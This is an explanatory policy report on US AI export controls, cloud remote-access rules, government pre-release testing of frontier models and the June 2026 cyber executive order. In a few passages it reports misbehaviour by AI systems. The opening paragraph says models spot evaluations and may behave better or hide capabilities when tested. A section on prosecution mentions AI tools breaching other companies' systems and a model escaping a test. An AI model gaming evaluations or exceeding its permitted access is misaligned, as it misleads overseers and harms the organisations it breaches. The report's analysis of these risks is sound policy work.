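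The tests themselves are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In another group's November experiment, described in METR's *Notes*, AI agents explored 19 tests of behavior and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. This is mainly a problem for tests of behavior, since a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, but it could also hide what it can do.

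Thorough tests with human volunteers take weeks, so the government can't run them on every model, and it can't run them at all on a model that doesn't exist yet. It needs a simpler way to choose which models to test. The most sensible rule would probably require a short notice for any training run above 10^25 operations, require companies with very large AI budgets to report regardless of compute, and base the serious decisions on test results. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above that threshold worldwide, including several Chinese ones that an American rule for developers could not cover. Even if the number is now several times larger, a small office could read a one-page notice about each.

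## When do export controls reach AI models and rented chips?

Under Commerce's reporting rules, the government would have learned about large AI models but could not have used the rules to stop any of them. Export controls are stronger because they can forbid a transaction until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a license. They have affected AI mostly through its chips. BIS's regulations included a control on model weights for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it would have needed a license to buy.

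### How an export license works

The rulebook is called the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to check four things before shipping:

- what the item is, since BIS gives each sensitive item a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them
- where it is going, with the tightest rules for Macau and for countries under an American arms embargo, including China
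- who will receive it, because BIS keeps a list of restricted companies and often treats a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company like its parent
- what the recipient will do with it, because even an ordinary item can need a license if the exporter knows that it will help build a missile

If the exporter needs a license, the outcome depends largely on the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a "presumption of approval," BIS normally grants the license, and under a "presumption of denial," it normally refuses. Case-by-case review falls between the two. License exceptions let an exporter that meets certain conditions skip the application.

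The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Suppose Kelisa Compute, a data center company in Malaysia, buys a thousand Nvidia chips. Sending them to China would be a "re-export". Handing them to another Malaysian company, or starting to use them for something else, would be an "in-country transfer". Either can require a license. The "foreign direct product" rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so BIS can regulate chips made in Taiwan.

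A deemed export occurs when a foreign national in the United States sees controlled technology or source code. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a deemed export needs a license whenever an export to that person's home country would. The home country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not cover equipment, so a foreign engineer in San Francisco can generally train a model on a controlled chip but might need a license to see the chip's design.

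BIS can also control a single company's exports with an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), export law allows these private letters for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS's regulations also allow them for some other uses, including military intelligence. Commerce has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

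Public restrictions often follow these letters. In August 2022, Nvidia told investors that the government had ordered it to get licenses for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China, and BIS published broader rules that October. A letter is quick and can close a gap before competitors learn about it, but outsiders can't see the government's reasons or check whether it treats similar companies alike. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic probably relied on this power, although Just Security calls the directive's breadth unprecedented.

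### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS worked out its approach to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, all older than the current AI boom. Latham & Watkins summarizes them:

| Year | Question | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | If a customer creates data on rented computers and sends it abroad, is the cloud company the exporter? | No, the customer is responsible for that export |
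| 2011 | Does a cloud company need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data? | No, because it is not the exporter of that data |
| 2014 | Does letting people run a program in the cloud count as exporting the program? | No, as long as they don't download it |

BIS based these opinions on particular facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules, but their logic extends easily to AI chips. When a customer abroad rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there, and only the customer's instructions and results cross the border. BIS's October 2022 chip controls therefore stopped Hebai AI, a fictional start-up in Shenzhen, from importing H100s, but generally left it free to rent them from Kelisa or from a cloud company in Virginia. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle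 East built businesses on such rentals.

Rentals are arguably better than sales because Kelisa can switch off a rented chip, while nobody can recover a chip that has reached Shenzhen. American companies may also earn money from the rental. But Hebai AI needs the chips only until it has finished training. It can then download the weights and run the model on weaker chips at home, where neither Kelisa nor BIS can switch it off.

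### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

BIS released the Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It took effect at once, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule set new limits on chips and created an entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

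King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) says the entry exempted all models with published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. Stopping the fictional developer Ostrander AI from sending a model to Brazil would make little sense if anyone there could download a better one. In January 2025, King & Spalding knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the control would have narrowed as open models improved.

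Because open weights were exempt, Ostrander would have needed a license to give its weights to one bank in São Paulo, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. BIS had a practical reason for the exemption, since no license can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But it meant that the strongest American control on weights would have depended on developers wanting to keep them secret.

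The license requirement for closed weights applied to every country. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Norway, could use a license exception if they kept the weights outside arms-embargoed countries and, from January 2026, in a facility that met specified security standards. Applications to send weights to companies from other countries faced a presumption of denial. Ostrander could therefore have run its model on its own secure servers in Brazil, but probably could not have gotten a license to send the weights to the bank. Permanent employees of American and allied companies were exempt from the deemed export requirement, so Ostrander could have given its foreign engineers access to its weights without a license.

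The control also covered model weights from foreign data centers that used advanced chips under American jurisdiction, even if a foreign company had only fine-tuned the model there (BIS, 2025). This would have included the large model that Skarvik Labs, the fictional Norwegian company, wanted to train, even if the company had trained it in Oslo on its own Nvidia chips.

But the entry covered only the weights. A Brazilian bank that sent questions to Ostrander's model over the internet would not have received the weights, so it could have used the model without a license. The entry would also have excluded most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because they fell below the entry's threshold.

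### A warning sign for cloud companies

The Diffusion Rule also dealt with foreigners who train models on American clouds, though much less directly than Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a sale may lead to an illegal export. A red flag does not by itself create a license requirement, but an exporter that sees one is supposed to ask questions. If it ignores the red flag, BIS may later treat it as having known about the violation.

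The new red flag applied when a cloud company helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the United States and the 18 allies. BIS saw a substantial risk that the finished weights would leave the country without a license and that the cloud company would have "aided and abetted" the violation. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

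Skarvik's plan to rent 32,000 chips would not have raised this flag, because Norway was one of the 18 allies. A Swiss company renting the same chips through a subsidiary in Delaware would have raised it. The 2024 cloud proposal would have covered Skarvik but not the Delaware subsidiary, because it applied to foreign customers whether or not their country was an ally and treated the subsidiary as a US person. The proposal would also have required a report to Commerce, whereas the red flag left the inquiry to the cloud company and its customer.

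BIS put a firmer condition on chips abroad. To use the new license exception, buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent out the chips to train 4E091 models for companies from outside those countries, unless BIS agreed. This let BIS influence rentals without classifying them as exports.

### Why Commerce abandoned the rule

Most of the opposition concerned chips. The rule required a license for advanced chips in every country, and for countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo it set a national limit of 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 to 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

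990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

A country could double its limit by reaching an agreement with the US government, and approved data center companies had separate allowances. The limit was still tight for any country that wanted its own large AI industry, since Skarvik's cluster alone would have used almost two-thirds of it.

Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule as soon as it appeared. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that its limits would push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. The European Commission complained that the rule divided the European Union, since only ten of its 27 members were on the list of close allies. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, was among those left out.

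Defenders replied that the limits would stop China from getting chips through third countries. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* backed the rule in April 2025 but wanted to tighten the exemption that let a buyer in most countries import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Anthropic feared that smugglers would combine many purchases just below that limit. It also suggested more generous treatment for countries with good safeguards. Other defenders doubted that Chinese companies could replace Nvidia abroad when they could not make enough advanced chips for customers at home. That was a strong reply in 2025, but it would have weakened as Chinese production grew, and the rule gave other countries a reason to help it grow.

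Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. Just Security quotes Commerce as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Commerce also objected that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The decision also covered the control on model weights, although that control had attracted much less criticism.

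BIS took another eighteen months to remove the rule from its regulations. It did so on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that BIS had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 was removed. BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

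The long delay made it unclear which chip controls still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of older controls and BIS had stopped enforcing it. Chinese companies may have used the confusion to buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that these sales had required a license since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relays a claim that the subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips, which, if even roughly right, is far more computing power than most smugglers could move.

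### Training models for weapons and military intelligence

On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS also published guidance on AI training for Chinese companies and others from arms-embargoed countries. It applied to training that would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance did not create new law. It explained how existing rules on end uses could require a license in three situations:

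- A company exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud company, knowing that the cloud company will use them for such training.
- A foreign cloud company that already has the chips starts using them for such training, which can count as an in-country transfer.
- An American person or company provides any other support for such training, knowing what it is for.

The rule on American support is the most important of these for cloud companies, because it can apply even if nothing crosses a border. Freshfields warns that Americans who support certain activities may need a license, even though remote access itself is not an export. A cloud company in Virginia could break the law by renting its chips to a Chinese missile laboratory without a license.

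Knowledge is hard to prove, even though willful blindness counts as knowledge. Hebai AI would say it was training a general-purpose chatbot, and that might well be true, but the same chatbot could later help an intelligence agency sort intercepted messages. The guidance works best against a customer with a known military connection, but BIS would struggle to use it against a commercial company whose model has both civilian and military uses.

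### Conditions on remote users

In 2026, BIS began to write remote access into its chip rules. A rule published in the Federal Register on January 15 made it easier to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to customers in China, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In return, exporters applying for a license must show that the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. They must also list any remote users who are in, or whose parent company is headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. Since the buyers are in China, the list could include most of a data center's customers. The rule gives Commerce a binding way to learn the names of cloud users, which its 2024 cloud proposal never did, but only for chips whose seller wants a license.

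The much broader rule of November 19, 2026 covers foreign data centers. It uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following a recent executive order. BIS (2026) made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. As an interim final rule, it became binding at once, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

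A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide case by case. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips. If Kelisa bought its chips for Malaysian banks and now wants to rent them to Hebai AI, Kelisa itself would need the license, even if it had bought the chips secondhand.

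"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

This is a low threshold. At the speed of Skarvik's chips, 760 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 2.4% of the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 threshold for models. Renting them would cost about $3.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. The measure is clearer than the cluster definition in Commerce's 2024 developer proposal, because an H100 gets the same score whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

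BIS adds together data centers that are "linked", meaning they share work and copy data as a single system, so Kelisa could not avoid the rule by spreading Hebai AI's chips over two connected sites. Hebai AI might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange so much data, but well for running finished models or generating training data.

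The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with an American parent are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files certain reports. Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

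| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American company ships H100s to China | Needs a license |
| An American company ships H100s to a Malaysian data center that will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | Needs a license |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Generally no license, unless the cloud company knows of a forbidden use |
| A Norwegian company rents 32,000 H100s in Virginia | Generally no license |
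| An American developer sends closed weights to a company in Brazil | No license because of training compute; rules on end uses still apply |
| A foreigner uses an American chatbot over the internet | Generally no license, but Commerce can intervene by letter |

The rule treats Virginia and Malaysia differently because of its legal basis. BIS is still controlling the movement and use of chips abroad, and a chip that stays in Virginia is never exported. The distinction may make some sense, because the FBI can take a court order to a data center in Virginia much more easily than to one in Malaysia. But the government still has no general rule requiring the company in Virginia to report what its Chinese customer is training.

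The rule's treatment of existing chips may be open to legal challenge. A data center operator that signs a new customer might argue that it has not transferred anything, since the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". But foreign operators may be reluctant to test this in court, because they need BIS's goodwill to buy their next chips.

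### Smuggling cases

Prosecutors have so far concentrated on physical smuggling. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, including to China. Investigators can trace such shipments through shipping papers, false labels and payments, whereas a remote rental leaves mainly a contract and login records, often held by a foreign company.

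Smuggling can be hard to tell apart from renting when a foreign data center has Chinese customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia, and American officials investigated whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. House Democrats are seeking records to find out whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The old rules might well have allowed Megaspeed to keep the chips and rent them out, but they would not have allowed it to pass the chips themselves to a Chinese company without a license.

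### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution since 2024. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access and penalize violations, as it does for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. On January 12, 2026, he asked the House to pass it under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It passed 369 to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026).

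The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction that is located elsewhere. Commerce would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes negligent as well as deliberate access, so carelessness could be enough for a violation. The bill does not restrict any particular chip or country. BIS would have to write those restrictions afterwards.

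Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have mainly Chinese AI companies in mind. ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, called the bill "urgently needed" to let BIS enforce its controls fully. But the bill's wording covers far more than chips. Software and technology are also items under American jurisdiction, so BIS might be able to require a license for foreigners to use an American AI model over the internet, even if its weights are never transferred. Cloud companies would have good reason to want a narrower definition.

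The Senate's version, which Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, gives examples of the concern, including training models that can help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber operations. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. On July 30, 2026, Freshfields wrote that the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. It does not appear to have become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

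A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on June 26, 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Companies might welcome some legal protection for such reports, but those that most need watching are the least likely to volunteer them.

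November's rule has made the Remote Access Security Act less urgent but not redundant. The act would let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States and would give its power over foreign data centers a firmer legal basis. McCormick, quoted by Latham & Watkins, argued for the bill on the grounds that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when bad actors trained models remotely on advanced chips. A data center challenging the new rule would cite that argument in court.

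### China's opposite approach

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

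A Chinese developer could therefore need permission to install a restricted model in a data center in Brazil, but could let Brazilians use the same model on a server in Shanghai. The Diffusion Rule would have made a similar distinction for American models. With 4E091 gone, the United States has no general control on sending model weights abroad. However, its June 2026 directive barred foreign nationals from even using two Anthropic models without a license.

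## How does the government test new models before release?

Officials have to test a model to learn what it can do, because an export license application shows Commerce where the model is going but very little about its abilities. If an American company has not yet released the model, officials need the company's consent to test it. CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, has run such tests since 2024. The June 2026 order gave the NSA the main role in judging models' hacking abilities, under a framework that the White House has kept secret.

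### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the institute into CAISI, the AI industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI's new task list, as summarized by SSTI, starts with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. CAISI nevertheless continued to test new models before their release.

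On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. A normal chatbot usually refuses to write software for breaking into a bank, so testing it would mostly measure how well it refuses. Testers also need to know what the model could do if a user tricked it or a thief removed its safeguards.

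Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how often a test led a developer to change or delay a model.

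Congress has not written CAISI's current duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so a future Commerce secretary could drop them. IFP, a think tank, calculated that doing everything the government has asked of CAISI could cost up to $84 million, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards. The total is less than the cost of renting the chips for a single training run of 10^26 operations.

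### What the published tests found

Most results CAISI has published since 2025 concern Chinese models. It can test many of these without an agreement because their developers publish the weights or sell access online. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

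*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) shows how CAISI tests a model's ability to hack. CAISI and its British counterpart published the report on Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, on July 23, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They ran two main tests.

In the first, ExploitBench, the testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The benchmark gives credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. But it never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

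In the second test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

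Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of completing the attack once or not at all in ten tries:

0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.15

The simulated network also had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access.

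The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Ordinary criminals have to use the public versions of the American models, with safeguards on, so the American lead in these tests may exaggerate how much more useful American models are to them.

In June 2026, CAISI's public reports seemed about to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the center to pause them while the government carried out that month's order. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about these reports and praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

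Any pause was short or did not cover Chinese models. The Kimi K3 report appeared about six weeks later, and NIST's list of the center's work also includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August. CAISI still tells the public far more about Chinese models than about the American models it tests before release.

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its stated role as the industry's main contact is the same. In *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA page updated in November 2026, Friesen (2024) traces the government's new vocabulary to Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026. On November 24, CAISSI published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves people's performance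 at a task. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

### Mythos and the order that Trump didn't sign

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company gave it only to about 50 organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House opposed a plan to add another 70, partly on national security grounds.

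IFP argued that the government was largely unprepared for Mythos, despite more than a year of warnings. Trump's advisers had mostly resisted AI safety rules, but they now began to consider some. The White House's cyber office met with technology companies and trade groups in late April. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office also discussed having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. When CAISI announced its three new agreements the next day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the move a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

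Trump was due to sign an order on testing at an Oval Office event with technology executives on May 21, but he canceled it hours beforehand. According to PBS, he said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him.

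The White House never released the draft, CBS News noted, but copies reached reporters and lobbyists. CyberScoop described it as a 90-day testing regime. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the draft with the order that Trump signed on June 2 and identifies two notable changes. The government's access before release fell from a maximum of 90 days to 30, and the officials in charge now had to consult the Secretary of Commerce. Trump therefore kept most of the plan he had rejected and shortened the part most likely to delay a product, though some people in the industry had wanted a maximum of 14 days.

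### The classified benchmark

Section 3 of the June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), covers testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. They had to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers, and Commerce through NIST.

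The benchmark will determine which models are "covered frontier models". The order does not specify a score, an amount of training compute or a list of tests. Training compute may not matter, so the benchmark could cover a model that Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed. But the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was bad at hacking would not be covered even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

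The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. The order doesn't make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The distinction hardly matters if the threshold is a simple score, but if it requires judgment, a developer could not predict the result.

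The NSA is a sensible choice in some ways. It breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so its staff can recognize a useful hacking tool and test models on secret techniques. For the same reason, it might want to use a model, or the flaws a model finds, in its own operations. The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and use. A strict requirement on use could stop the NSA from using its test access for spying, but the order leaves the details to the framework.

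Developers care about these protections because they would be giving the government some of their most valuable property. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials might ask more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests. It adds that a government store of such information could become a target for attackers.

A developer can ask whether a model qualifies while still developing it. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. Anthropic's 50 organizations are an example. The order also directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to these models where appropriate.

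Section 3 ends with a clause that rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for companies that build new models or make them available. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or release a model that the NSA considers dangerous, without breaking the order. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it does not restrict Commerce's powers under export law, which Commerce used against two Anthropic models ten days later.

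### Which release do the 30 days come before?

The order lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". Several news reports described this differently. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described companies sharing models before releasing them to the public, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) put the 30 days before a broader release. Because companies usually give a model to partners before releasing it to the public, these descriptions can place the government's access weeks later than the order does.

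Suppose Ostrander AI, the fictional developer, plans to give a new model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 15.

| | Order's text | Thirty days before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Government access can start | September 1 | October 16 |
| Banks get the model | October 1 | October 1 |
| Public gets the model | November 15 | November 15 |

Under the order's text, the government could test the model for a month before any bank had it. Under the alternative reading, the banks would have it for 15 days before the government did, and a thief could steal it from one of them during that time. The word "other" in the order also suggests that it treats the government as a trusted partner, with first access.

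The text fits less well if Ostrander has no trusted partners and plans to release the model directly to the public, because there is then no partner release from which to count back 30 days. This gap matters for developers that publish their weights, since they often have no partner stage and cannot recall the model if a later test finds a problem. The order doesn't deal with these cases, though the framework may.

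Thirty days is also a maximum, so Ostrander could offer the government three days and still follow the order. It would not have to wait for the results. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full period.

A month is probably enough for automated hacking tests, since CAISI and its British counterpart published preliminary results for Kimi K3 within a week. It leaves much less room for experiments with human volunteers or for fixing what testers find. Ostrander might need to retrain the model and have the government test it again, and the order provides no extra time for this. Trump's choice of 30 days over 90 therefore matters most when a test finds a serious problem.

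### Fixing flaws faster

The June 2026 order also deals with the attacks that models like Mythos make easier. Section 2 required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, together with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in mid-July. It is part of the Treasury and was already operating by then, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

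A clearinghouse is useful because many companies rely on the same software. If a hundred banks use AI to search a free program for flaws, they may all find the same ones and each report them to the few volunteers who maintain it. Gold Eagle is meant to prevent this by coordinating the searches. It then checks that a reported flaw is real, decides how urgent it is, and helps distribute the fix. The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws.

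Joining the clearinghouse is voluntary. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted soon after the launch that the White House had not explained how companies would join or how the clearinghouse would protect what they shared. That protection is critical because hackers could exploit a list of serious, unfixed flaws. Funding could also be a problem, as the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

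By September, states and private groups were starting similar projects, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. More places to report flaws could help companies that distrust the federal government, but could also bring back the duplication that Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent.

### Prosecuting hackers who use AI

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It lists three existing federal laws, on identity fraud, computer hacking, and wire fraud, which apply whether or not the offender uses AI. It does not create new crimes or longer sentences, which the President could not do by executive order.

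The instruction may still affect which cases prosecutors choose. It is likely to have the least effect on foreign hackers, whom the United States often cannot arrest. The order also mentions people who use "AI agents" to get data illegally, which raises the question of whether AI companies could be prosecuted for what their models do. In late July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The main hacking law generally requires someone to have entered a computer intentionally, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a developer whose model had escaped from a test without anyone's knowledge. A developer that knew about such a risk and ignored it would be more exposed to prosecution.

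### The government as a customer

Three days after signing the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the military and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agencies must make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and lawful. Meeting the second requirement will presumably involve testing the systems.

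The memorandum also directs the defense and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects that this could include sharing information and running joint tests. As a result, the NSA may judge a developer's model, help protect it from spies, and work for one of the developer's biggest customers. This gives developers a strong commercial reason to join a voluntary program. It could also make officials reluctant to criticize a model that their agencies rely on.

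### The framework that few people have read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by its deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. On August 4, White House staff met with those three companies as well as Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

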